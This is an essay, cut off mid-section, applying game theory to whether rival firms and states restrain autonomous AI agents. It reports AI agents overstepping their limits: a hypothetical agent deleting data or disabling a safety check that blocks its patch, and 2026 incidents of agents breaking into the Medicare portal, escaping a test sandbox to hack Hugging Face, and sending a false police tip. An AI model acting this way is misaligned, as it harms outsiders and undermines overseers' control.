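# Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken: which game describes restraint on autonomous AI

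## The three games and the choice between tools and autonomous agents

Firms and governments can use artificial intelligence (AI) as a tool, keeping a person in charge of every step that matters while the system advises, drafts and carries out bounded tasks. Or they can give the system a goal and let it act on its own, which is often faster and cheaper but lets mistakes spread further before anyone notices them. Whether a firm or government can hold back from autonomous AI without losing out depends partly on what its rivals do. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, has three simple models for situations of this kind: the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken. They lead to quite different expectations about restraint.

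Suppose a retailer runs an online shop and receives a security notice about a code library the shop uses. With a tool, an engineer asks which parts of the shop use the library, reviews the patch the tool proposes, runs the tests and decides when the change goes live. That might take an afternoon. With an agent, the engineer has given a standing instruction to keep the shop secure and running. The agent picks up the notice at three in the morning, edits the code, runs the tests and pushes the change to the live site. The security hole stays open for minutes instead of a day, and the company needs fewer engineers. But the agent might delete a table of orders that looks like old data, or switch off a safety check that keeps blocking its patch, and customers may notice before the company does. The damage would fall partly on the retailer and partly on customers, the payment company or anyone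 else whose systems the agent can reach.

A competing retailer faces the same choice. If only one of them uses agents, it can cut prices and add features faster, and the other, which kept its engineers involved, loses business. If both use agents, they lose much of that advantage and both take on the risk.

### Where the line between tools and agents runs

Tool-like AI advises or carries out bounded tasks while a person decides each consequential step. An autonomous agent pursues a goal over many steps and acts without approval for each one. The same model can be used either way. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of bargaining with AI help, kept the model constant and varied its role. As an advisor, it proposed moves and the person decided. As a coach, it criticised the person's draft moves, and as a delegate, it acted while the person watched. Each game had three players, so one person's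 use of AI changed the offers and gains available to the other two.

Some writers want the world to stay mostly with tools. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He would prohibit systems that combine all three and allow most others, with more precautions for those that combine two. His "Tool AI" has to stay under human control. People must remain closely involved and keep key decisions for themselves. Where a system does act by itself, its makers must guarantee limits on what it can do and give a justified numerical estimate of the probability of failure. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre argues that such systems can deliver almost everything people want from AGI, though he concedes that some medical advances would come later.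 The physicist Max Tegmark similarly proposes developing every AI tool that meets national safety standards at full speed, and holding AGI back until its makers can show that they control it.

Both proposals draw a slightly different line from the one that matters for the two retailers. Aguirre and Tegmark care about whether people can control a system, so they accept a self-driving car even though nobody approves each turn of the wheel. By the same reasoning, a software agent that its owner can reliably limit and shut down might count as a tool. It would still be an autonomous agent as defined above and would still put pressure on competitors. An agreement to forgo AGI would therefore leave much of the choice between tools and agents open.

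Restraint on autonomy may also be quicker to reverse than a halt in development. Aguirre notes that an extremely general and capable system may be hard to build in a form that nobody can easily turn autonomous. If so, a firm that holds back will often own or rent the same model that its rival already runs as an autonomous agent, and it can switch within days. A country that has stopped developing advanced AI would take much longer to catch up.

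### Four outcomes and two subtractions

Take two rivals with two moves each. To restrain is to keep to tool-like AI, and to deploy is to put autonomous agents to work. That gives four outcomes, and game theorists label a player's payoff in each with a letter:

- R, the reward, when both restrain
- T, the temptation, when it alone deploys
- S, the sucker's payoff, when it alone restrains
- P, the punishment, when both deploy

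A payoff covers everything the player cares about, including harm. All four payoffs belong in the comparison, but this is easy to forget during a rivalry. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes a 1903 British army memo about building a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built and if both did, and it favoured building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. Jervis points out that this omission strongly biased the analysis. The argument "if we don't deploy agents, they will" likewise covers T, S and P but omits R, the payoff when neither side deploys.

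A dominant choice is better for a player whatever the other does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium can still be bad for both players.

Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes the games by two payoff differences, greed and fear. Greed is T − R, the gain from deploying against a rival that restrains. Fear is P − S, the loss a player avoids by deploying against a rival that has already deployed. The three matrices below use Clifton's numbers with the moves renamed. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

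### The prisoner's dilemma: restraint collapses

| | Rival restrains | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Deploy** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Here T > R > P > S, so greed and fear are both positive. Deploying gives 0 instead of −1 if the rival restrains, and −2 instead of −3 if the rival deploys. Deploying is therefore dominant for both players, and they end up with −2 each when they could have had −1 each by restraining. Trust does not help, because a player who is sure the other will restrain still does better by deploying. A promise to restrain is worth little unless breaking it carries a penalty. Restraint can last only if somebody changes the payoffs or the players meet repeatedly, so that today's move affects later ones.

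The prisoner's dilemma dates from early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the RAND Corporation, persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row to see whether real people would arrive at what is now called a Nash equilibrium. The mathematician Albert Tucker, addressing an audience of psychologists at Stanford, supplied the story of a prosecutor who holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each a deal to confess against the other. Many accounts also credit Tucker with the name, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) reports that the name's earliest known appearance in print is in a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

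### The stag hunt: restraint holds if each side trusts the other

| | Rival restrains | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Deploy** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a stag hunt, R > T, P > S and R > P. Greed is now negative, so a player who expects the other to restrain prefers to restrain too. Fear is still positive, so a player who expects the other to deploy prefers to deploy. The game has two equilibria, joint restraint and joint deployment, and both players prefer joint restraint. Some authors call this an assurance game, a trust dilemma or a coordination game.

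The stag hunt story comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the rest go hungry. Jervis, a political scientist, used it in 1978 to explain why states that want the same thing can still fail to get it. Every hunter's first choice is the stag, but the hunt can still fail if one hunter doesn't understand the situation, can't resist a passing rabbit, or suspects that another hunter is unreliable. Voicing the suspicion makes things worse, since it gives the others a reason to leave first.

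How much a player must trust the rival before restraining depends on the payoffs. If q is the player's estimate of the probability that the rival will restrain, then with the numbers above, restraining is worth 3q and deploying is worth 2q + (1 − q), so restraint is the better choice when q exceeds one half. If the lone restrainer's payoff falls from 0 to −3, the player has to be more than 80 percent sure of the rival, although both still prefer joint restraint to every other outcome. Jervis makes the same point with a hunter who will starve without food today and is likely to take the rabbit, however much he likes venison and trusts his companions. A firm with two months of cash left may be in a similar position.

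### Chicken: one side yields

| | Rival restrains | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Deploy** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other. A driver who swerves alone loses face, and if neither swerves, they crash. The payoffs rank T > R > S > P. Greed is positive because each player would rather be the only one to deploy than have both hold back. Fear is negative because a player whose rival has deployed does better by holding back. The game has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes, and in each of them one side deploys while the other holds back. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which it is the one that deploys.

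This gives each of them a reason to commit early and visibly. In Clifton's example, a driver can throw the steering wheel out of the window, so that only the other driver can swerve. A firm might do something similar by dismissing the engineers who could have run the system by hand. The danger is that both commit at once. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses at random. With these payoffs, each deploys 10 percent of the time, so they crash in 1 percent of encounters. The usual references for chicken in international politics are Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about bargaining and threats in the nuclear age, and the political scientist Glenn Snyder. Snyder's 1971 article used both chicken and the prisoner's dilemma to model how states behave in crises.

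### Deadlock and harmony

Two other games pose little dilemma. In deadlock, which has the ranking T > P > R > S, both players deploy and both prefer that to joint restraint, so there is no bargain to reach. In harmony, restraint is the better choice whatever the other player does, so it needs neither trust nor a treaty. Tegmark expects the United States and China to hold AGI back out of national self-interest, which comes close to saying that they are playing harmony but don't yet realize it.

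Deploying is dominant in both deadlock and the prisoner's dilemma, so the two are easy to confuse. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has players choose between safe and unsafe development in each round, with T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. A single round is a deadlock, because two players who choose unsafe development do better than two who choose safe development. Private and joint interest conflict only over the whole race, because unsafe choices build up a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of escaping that loss, so two safe players do better once the risk passes about 13 percent.

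| Game | Ranking | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | positive | positive | collapses, to the regret of both |
| Stag hunt | R > T, P > S, R > P | negative | positive | holds if each trusts the other |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | positive | negative | one side yields |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | positive | positive | neither side wants it |
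| Harmony | R > T, S > P | negative | negative | holds without trust |

### The same technology, two different games

Nuclear weapons show why we need to specify the move before naming the game. Suppose that building an arsenal lowers a state's payoff by 1, and that a state with the only arsenal can extract 3 from its rival. A state then gets 2 if it alone builds (T), 0 if neither builds (R), −1 if both build (P) and −3 if only its rival builds (S). This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both states build and end up with −1 instead of 0.

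The decision to use the weapons can be a stag hunt. Suppose both states can retaliate after an attack, but a first strike destroys some of the other side's missiles. Peace has a payoff of 0. Striking a rival that had not planned to attack yields −5, because the rival retaliates with its surviving missiles. If both strike, each gets −8, and a state that holds its fire while the other attacks gets −10. These payoffs give R > T > P > S, the ordering of a stag hunt. Neither state wants to strike a peaceful rival, but each would rather strike than wait if it believes an attack is coming. If a first strike could not reduce the retaliation at all, neither state would gain by striking, whatever the other did, and the game would become harmony.

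Even in arms races, states do not always rank the outcomes the same way. Clifton calls the arms race one of the most prominent applications of the prisoner's dilemma, while Jervis, in his version of Rousseau's stag hunt, describes states that rank mutual disarmament first. Both can be right about different states, because a government that wants to dominate its neighbour will rank the four outcomes differently from one that only wants to be left alone.

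Training a more capable AI model and letting it act without approval are separate decisions. A company could face a prisoner's dilemma over training and a stag hunt over deployment, or the reverse.

### Who is playing

The players differ too. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes several overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, each with its own incentives. Three kinds of player matter most in the choice between tools and agents.

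A developer that sells access to its models only as tools may lose customers to one that offers agents, while much of the harm from a badly behaved agent falls on the customer who bought it. A hospital that lets an agent change prescriptions will answer for the results itself, so it may well keep requiring a doctor's approval whatever nearby hospitals do. A retailer with thin margins and forgiving customers might not keep human approval if its competitors dropped it. States have the broadest reason to care about the harm, since damage to any of their citizens or companies is a loss to them. They also have the most to fear from falling behind, at least in military matters.

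*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios built on the classic games, includes one in which a defence minister negotiates with a rival state over strike drones that can find and kill targets without human confirmation. Joint limits would preserve rough parity and reduce the chance of accidental escalation. Joint acceleration would mean a dangerous arms race. Accelerating while the rival keeps to its limits would bring a decisive advantage in the air, and the minister ranks that outcome first. The scenario is a prisoner's dilemma because it assumes that ranking. A minister who feared losing control of the drones more than he valued the advantage would rank joint limits first, which would make the game a stag hunt.

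Individual users are players too. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models people deciding whether to check an AI system's output or pass it on unchecked. Skipping the check can benefit each user, but when most people skip it, shared standards of accuracy decline, which creates a population-wide prisoner's dilemma. *Game Theory*, a chapter of an online AI safety textbook, raises a similar worry about companies. By racing to deploy AI, they could end up with an economy in which AI systems make all the important decisions and people can no longer steer it.

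These players also influence one another. A government that makes developers pay for the damage their agents do changes the developers' game, and perhaps its own game with other governments.

### What models of AI races can show

Most of the formal work concerns a different choice, between racing towards AGI or superintelligence and slowing down. In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states choose whether to pause or race, and the model sets the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a single prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which the stable outcome is mutual sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the prisoner's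 dilemma matrix but rejects it, arguing that racing is not in a country's own interest.

Abraham and colleagues' coordination game is a stag hunt, and so is the "Trust" world of Roussel and colleagues. Of Roussel and colleagues' other worlds, "Safe Harmony" is the harmony game, and "Preemption" covers the prisoner's dilemma and every other case in which both sides racing is the only stable outcome. In "Subversion", the leading state pauses while the one behind it races.

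The results carry over less easily, because each model rests on assumptions about who wins and who is harmed. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, exactly one country develops AGI, and it receives more than the other. A country that accelerates alone improves its odds of winning, but if either country accelerates, both face the same loss from catastrophe. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from accelerating alone is larger than that loss, and a stag hunt if it is smaller.

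No other game is possible in that set-up. Once one country has accelerated, the other suffers the harm of catastrophe whatever it does, so accelerating as well adds no harm and evens up the race. Fear is therefore always positive, which rules out chicken and harmony. The shared harm also makes joint acceleration worse than joint patience, which rules out deadlock. By contrast, if the retailer brings in agents when its competitor already uses them, it takes on new harm because it loses more orders and angers more customers. That added harm can make fear negative, so chicken and harmony become possible.

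Conclusions about the race to AGI would apply to the choice between tools and agents only under four conditions. First, the gain from deploying agents alone would have to be large and hard for a competitor to win back, as it is when the first to finish takes a prize. Most firms that adopt agents get ongoing savings that a competitor can match later. Second, the harm would have to fall on both sides, regardless of whose agents caused it. Third, there would have to be few players. Roussel and colleagues justify using two players by citing the concentration of computing power and talent, but thousands of companies can rent the same agent. Fourth, the decision would have to be hard to reverse. In these models, AGI arrives once and ends the game, whereas a company whose agents perform badly can put its engineers back in charge if it still employs them.

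One part of Roussel and colleagues' model applies well to the choice between tools and agents. They treat safety as a tax on capability, because checks and staged releases slow a state down while lowering the risk. Human approval similarly makes an AI system slower and more expensive to run, but gives a person a chance to catch mistakes. A full pause brings maximum safety in their model, whereas keeping to tools does not, because an engineer can still approve a bad patch.

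The strike drone case comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, because there are two states, the side that moves alone gains a decisive edge, and accidental escalation would hurt both. The case of the two retailers meets hardly any of them. For the retailers, a result about racing to AGI is suggestive at most, and the answer depends on more ordinary facts, such as how many orders a bad patch destroys and who pays for them.

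## Estimating who bears the harm and what a lone deployer gains

To find out which game they are playing, the two retailers have to estimate the harm and the gains. They can find some of the numbers in their own accounts but have to guess others, and a different guess may well change the answer.

### Four kinds of harm

A mistake by one retailer's agent can hurt the retailer itself, its competitor, people outside the contest, or everybody at once.

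Own-borne harm (a) falls on the firm that deployed the agent. If the agent deletes a table of orders, the shop loses the sales, pays engineers to rebuild the table and loses some customers for good. Imposed harm (e) falls on the rival. An agent that checks a competitor's prices thousands of times a minute could knock the competitor's site offline, and a scandal at one shop may make customers wary of both.

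Some of the harm falls on third parties outside the game, such as a customer whose address leaks or a payment company that has to reverse 10,000 charges. This may be the largest part of the damage, but neither retailer's payoff includes it. Both retailers can even profit at outsiders' expense. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reviews research in which independent pricing algorithms learned to hold prices above the competitive level, both in laboratory games and in the German retail petrol market. If the retailers' agents did the same, joint deployment would look attractive to both retailers because their customers would be paying higher prices.

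Shared harm hits both players, no matter whose agent causes it. It can arise when many firms run copies of the same agent and all make the same mistake at once. With human staff, one person's error often offsets another's. Hadfield and Koh give the example of the 2010 "Flash Crash", which wiped about $1 trillion off share values in 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made it worse.

To estimate a and e, a shop should count only the harm an agent adds, because tools also do damage when an engineer approves a bad patch. Suppose a shop gives its agent 100,000 tasks a year and one in 20,000 goes seriously wrong. That makes five serious mistakes a year, compared with one when engineers approved each step, so the agent adds four. If the average mistake does $60,000 of damage, the extra expected harm is $240,000 a year. If the shop bears $24,000 of each $60,000, third parties bear $33,000 and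 the rival bears $3,000, then a is $96,000, harm to third parties is $132,000 and e is $12,000. These figures are invented, but a shop could replace several of them with its own after a few months' trial.

### Who paid for the incidents of 2026

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that a minister later tabled in parliament. The agent, an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to the Medicare portal, where it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts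 of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or deleted anything.

The direct damage was small, and much of the cost came from working out what had happened. Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, spent days checking the weakness and securing the server, with analysts working overnight. The government also set up a taskforce and commissioned a review, all at taxpayers' expense.

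OpenAI bore some of the harm too. It had to search through billions of agent runs to find the breach. White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised to members of parliament and described a new system for stepping in when agents turn out to be capable of unauthorised actions. OpenAI also faces stricter regulation in Australia. Its competitors will have to follow the same rules, so the burden its mistake places on them counts as imposed harm.

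In July, another OpenAI agent escaped from the closed environment of a security test, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, as Cameron described in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (2026). OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agent was responsible, according to Stimson's *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* (2026). The agent first broke into an isolated computing environment on Modal, another company's platform, and compromised accounts on four services in all, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026).

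Anthropic has had similar failures. In September 2026, it published an assessment of cases in which its Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In October, it disclosed that a Claude model had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website; the police marked the tip as spam.

| Incident | Who it hurt | Kind of harm | Who bore the first cost |
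|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | An Australian government agency | Third-party | Australian taxpayers |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Another AI company | Imposed or third-party | Hugging Face |
| Modal and other services, July 2026 | Online services and their users | Third-party | The services and account holders |
| Claude cybersecurity tests, disclosed by September 2026 | Outside organisations | Third-party | Those organisations |
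| False police tip, disclosed in October 2026 | Philadelphia police | Third-party | The police |

The Hugging Face case could go in either category, depending on who the players are. The damage is imposed harm if the contest is between OpenAI and Hugging Face, but harm to a bystander if it is between OpenAI and Google.

In all five cases, outsiders bore the first harm. The cases probably overstate how much of the harm from agents falls on other people, because a shop whose agent deletes the shop's orders has little reason to tell anyone, whereas the victim of a break-in can complain. All five also come from AI developers' own testing, training or internal use, where there was no paying customer to suffer the loss. They are better evidence of what developers risk when they let agents act on their own than of what a retailer risks when it rents one.

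### What sends the harm back to the deployer

Outsiders' losses matter to a deployer only if it has to bear them itself. Courts, insurers and customers can make it do so, but each misses a large share of the losses.

After the Medicare breach, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). But the obvious offence, unauthorised access to restricted data, requires intention or knowledge. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), called AI agents "a poor fit" for such offences. An agent isn't a legal person and can't hold intent, so a prosecutor would have to show that the company had it, which is very hard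 when the agent did something nobody directed or foresaw.

In November, a reporter asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he gave no direct answer. By then his government planned to create an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties, including on companies that are slow to report incidents (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The review had also suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence for a developer that doesn't take reasonable steps to stop its model doing harm. This would avoid Hattie's problem, because prosecutors would not need to prove that anybody intended the break-in. The government doesn't expect to introduce its AI safety legislation until 2027.

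According to White, Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, said that companies asking for new rules often don't know how much they are already regulated, and that existing cybersecurity rules apply directly to what frontier AI firms do.

Civil claims for compensation face a related difficulty because, as Hadfield and Koh point out, few legal systems hold a person or company liable for acts that it couldn't have foreseen or avoided. Even strict product liability, which doesn't require victims to prove carelessness, has exceptions for unforeseeable behaviour by the buyer and for outside causes. The law on human agents, such as employees and brokers, generally holds the employer or client responsible only for what the agent had real or apparent authority to do.

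These limits matter more as instructions get broader. An engineer who tells an agent to install one patch can foresee roughly what might go wrong, but a manager who tells it to make $1 million can't. So the more freedom a firm gives its agent, the easier it may become to argue that the damage was unforeseeable, and the firm may then have to count less of that damage as its own.

Own-borne harm also depends on the shop's insurance. Suppose the shop's agent does $132,000 of extra harm to outsiders each year, and they recover a third of it, or $44,000, from the shop. Own-borne harm rises from $96,000 to $140,000. If an insurer pays those claims and charges the same premium whether or not the shop uses agents, own-borne harm falls back to $96,000, and the insurer and its other customers bear the cost. Own-borne harm stays at $140,000 if the insurer adds $44,000 to the premium of a shop that uses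 agents, or if the policy excludes damage by agents. A shop therefore has to check its policy's exclusions, deductible and limit before it can fill in *a*.

An insurer must estimate a risk to price it, which is harder when many customers use copies of the same agent. Ten thousand shops that rent one agent might all make a claim in the same week. Excluding such claims from the policy protects the insurer and gives each shop a stronger reason to be careful, but victims can then recover only what the shop itself can pay.

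Sometimes a deployer bears almost none of the harm it risks. Medicare manages data for more than 27 million people, according to VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026). If an agent leaked all of it and a court awarded each person A$100, the bill would be A$2.7 billion. A very large company might be able to pay, but a contractor with A$5 million in assets would go bankrupt after covering less than 0.2 percent. If the chance of such a leak is one in 1,000 each year, the expected harm is A$2.7 million a year, but the contractor's expected loss is only A$5,000. That loss would be the same if the court awarded A$1,000 per person. Lawyers call a firm in this position judgment-proof.

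Customers can punish a deployer without going to court, but only if they find out about the damage and can go elsewhere. Information Age found that OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to identify the Medicare breach and about four more to report it, and that it sent the report to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff noticed it a day and a half later. Australians can't move their Medicare records to a competitor, and many have never bought anything from OpenAI. A retailer is more exposed because an angry customer can easily order from a competitor. That threat weakens once competing retailers also use agents and the customer has nowhere better to go.

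### What human approval costs

A firm's gain from letting agents act alone includes the time its engineers no longer spend on approvals. If they approve 20,000 steps a year at six minutes each, that takes 2,000 hours, or $150,000 at $75 an hour. The firm should add the cost of delay, such as the extra hours a security hole stays open, and subtract the cost of running the agent. It should not subtract the value of the mistakes engineers catch, because the estimate of the harm the firm itself bears already includes them.

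There are few good measurements of how much efficiency firms give up if they have to keep people in the loop. Hadfield and Koh list this among the open questions for economists.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the code. This suggests that a firm that stops requiring approval won't save all of its engineers' wages, because in most cases they do part of the work. But the figure counts code changes rather than hours, so a change where an engineer spent ten seconds choosing between two options counts the same as one where an engineer spent a day rewriting the code. A retailer's routine patches may also need less help than a leading AI lab's code.

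Experiments can help estimate how much accuracy the approvals add. Hadfield and Koh cite a fact-checking study by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, in which letting the AI decide when it was confident enough and leaving the other cases to people came close to the best possible arrangement. If that holds more widely, a firm could get much of the gain from autonomy while keeping people for the doubtful cases, and would gain little more by removing them. The result may not carry over to a live database, where a deleted table of orders might be harder to correct than a wrong verdict on a factual claim.

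Approval can also introduce mistakes. In a model by Zhong that Hadfield and Koh describe, work passes along a chain of reviewers, each of whom may correct errors or add new ones. For yes-or-no decisions with a known right answer, the reviewer with the highest ratio of errors corrected to errors introduced should decide last. Suppose an engineer corrects 30 percent of errors and introduces errors in 2 percent of cases, a ratio of 15. An AI reviewer that corrects 40 percent and introduces errors in 5 percent of cases has a ratio of 8, so the engineer should decide last. If a better AI reviewer still corrected 40 percent but introduced errors in only 2 percent of cases, its ratio would be 20. The engineer would then do more good at an earlier stage, and requiring human approval at the end would make the shop slower and less accurate.

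### Why the gain and the loss differ

The lone-deployer gain (g) is what a shop gains when only it uses agents. The lone-restrainer loss (l) is what it loses when only its rival uses them. Both are measured from joint restraint and exclude harm. Which game the shops are in depends largely on whether each is larger or smaller than the harm the shop itself bears.

A lone deployer's gain, g, can be larger than its rival's loss, l. Suppose the deployer saves $150,000 of engineers' time on approvals and, by adding features faster, wins customers from the rival who bring in $60,000 of profit. Then g is $210,000, but l is only $60,000, because the saving on engineers' time doesn't affect the rival.

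The loss can just as easily be the larger of the two. If the rival can't repay a bank loan without the missing $60,000 and has to close, l is the value of the whole business. A cautious shop with thin margins might therefore deploy agents out of fear, even if it expected little profit from them.

When both shops deploy, much of the saving is likely to go to customers because competition lowers prices. The payoff for joint deployment includes whatever the shops keep.

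Both numbers also depend on how long the lead lasts. If the slower shop can rent the same agent and have it running within three months, it loses $15,000 instead of $60,000, and the faster shop gains $52,500 instead of $210,000. The shops should then count only three months of harm as well, so that the gains and the harm cover the same period.

Some early leads may grow instead of fading. A firm can use the data its agents produce to improve them, and it can copy each improvement to all its agents at once. Hadfield and Koh argue that this could make costs fall as a firm expands and push an industry towards a few large companies. Agents may also make big organisations easier to coordinate, which could help a successful firm move into other industries. A retailer that rents its agent is less able to pull ahead, because the developer may use the retailer's data to improve the agent and then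 sell it to competitors.

### Does being first bring lasting dominance?

Estimates of g and l differ much more for states. People who want their country to race towards AGI expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as a lead large enough for complete world domination. If they are right, both the gain from being first and the loss from being second are enormous.

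*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, sets out the case for racing before arguing against it. Supporters of racing assume that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it while rivals don't brings a decisive advantage, that a nation's security depends on who gets it, and that others are already racing or soon will be. They expect AGI to automate most labour and speed up research, producing an economic lead that would turn into a military one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay reportedly influenced policy circles in the United States, wrote that in this race "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

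Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead in AI would let one country dominate another. If AI capability were measured in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but it doesn't follow that it could dominate one at level 29. Military strength also depends on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and better software doesn't quickly lead to factories that can build them.

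They also think a large lead would be hard to keep. Returns to additional computing power and data may diminish, making further progress harder for the leader, while followers can train their systems on the leader's outputs. Rivals could also steal the model. When the paper appeared in 2025, they rated AI companies' cybersecurity at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five means being able to hold off a determined attack by a powerful state. A country that feared domination could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

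The main reply is that AI could speed up its own development. If each system helps to design a better successor, a lead of a few months could grow into a very large gap in capability before anyone caught up. More efficient algorithms might let the leader escape diminishing returns, and AI might help it protect its models from theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that none of their points is conclusive, but answer that such rapid self-improvement would also make the leading country more likely to lose control of its systems. A country that can't control its AI has no decisive advantage. This is a strong answer for anyone who already takes loss of control seriously, but it will do little to persuade someone who thinks the leader could keep control.

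Nuclear weapons may limit what the winner could do with its lead. The political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI would allow neither a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power nor a perfect defence against retaliation. Nobody could test such an attack in realistic conditions beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons around or disconnect its systems from networks. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear power. If Fearon is right, l is much smaller than talk of domination suggests, but only for countries with a secure nuclear arsenal.

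Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less sure that nuclear deterrence would survive. They warn that AI could help find submarines and missiles, or disable the systems that command them. This is in tension with their doubts about decisive advantage, because a country that could find its rival's submarines would have gained a great deal by being first. They add that merely believing that a rival can do this might be enough to cause a crisis. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller similarly argues that leaders act on what they think AGI can do, so a lead that turns out to be worth little could still set off an attack. Predicting what a government will do therefore requires that government's own estimate of g and l, however mistaken.

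Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also express their argument as payoffs, but warn that only the order of the numbers matters. In the view they oppose, a country gets 3 if nobody races, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does. Compared with joint restraint, racing alone is better by 1 and being left behind is worse by 3. They then lower the payoff for joint racing from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a decisive advantage is less likely than its supporters think. Racing alone is then no better than joint restraint.

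The new payoffs support restraint less than they appear to. A country that is certain its rival will hold back now gets 3 whether it races or holds back. If it has any doubt, it does better by racing, because it gets 1 instead of 0 if the rival races too. The revision also keeps the payoff for being left behind at 0. But if a small lead doesn't bring domination, being slightly behind should be less dangerous, so that payoff should rise too. If it rose above 1, a country would do better to hold back even against a rival that was racing. Beyond the matrix, the paper also argues that a country that races makes its rivals more likely to race, and that deterrence and agreements can make them less likely to.

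All of this concerns building AGI. A lead in deploying agents should usually be easier to close, except where a few days are enough to win a battle or destroy a command centre. For the retailers, the closest equivalent to a decisive advantage is a competitor going bankrupt.

### A worksheet

The table below lists the estimates for one shop over a year. Each quantity needs a low and a high figure as well as a best guess, because a conclusion that holds only for the best guess isn't very reliable. A shop can measure several of the entries, at least after a trial, but a government filling in the same table for a military rivalry would have to guess nearly all of them.

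| Quantity | Where the estimate comes from | Example | Measured or guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra serious mistakes | Incident logs with and without approval | 4 | Measured after a trial, guessed before |
| Own-borne harm (a) | Repairs, lost orders, lost customers, compensation and premiums | $140,000 | Repairs and premiums measured, the rest partly guessed |
| Imposed harm (e) | Damage to the rival's systems and reputation | $12,000 | Guessed |
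| Harm to third parties | Outsiders' losses after compensation | $88,000 | Mostly guessed |
| Shared harm | Failures that hit every shop at once | No figure | Guessed |
| Cost of approval | Number of approvals, minutes for each and hourly pay | $150,000 | Measured |
| Lone-deployer gain (g) | Approval cost saved, plus profit from customers won | $210,000 | Saving measured, customers guessed |
| Lone-restrainer loss (l) | Profit from customers lost, or the whole business if it fails | $60,000 | Guessed |
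| Length of the lead | Time the rival needs to switch to agents | 12 months | Guessed |

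## Ranking the four outcomes and identifying the game

The retailers can identify their game by adding and subtracting their estimates. The model here is a simple illustration, not a published result. It assumes that the two retailers are alike and that harms add up, so if both use agents, each suffers the damage from its own agents plus the damage from the other's. Adding harms is reasonable for deleted orders and overloaded websites, but not for a catastrophe that would ruin both retailers whoever caused it.

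### From estimates to payoffs

Joint restraint is the baseline, so R = 0 and the other payoffs are gains or losses compared with it.

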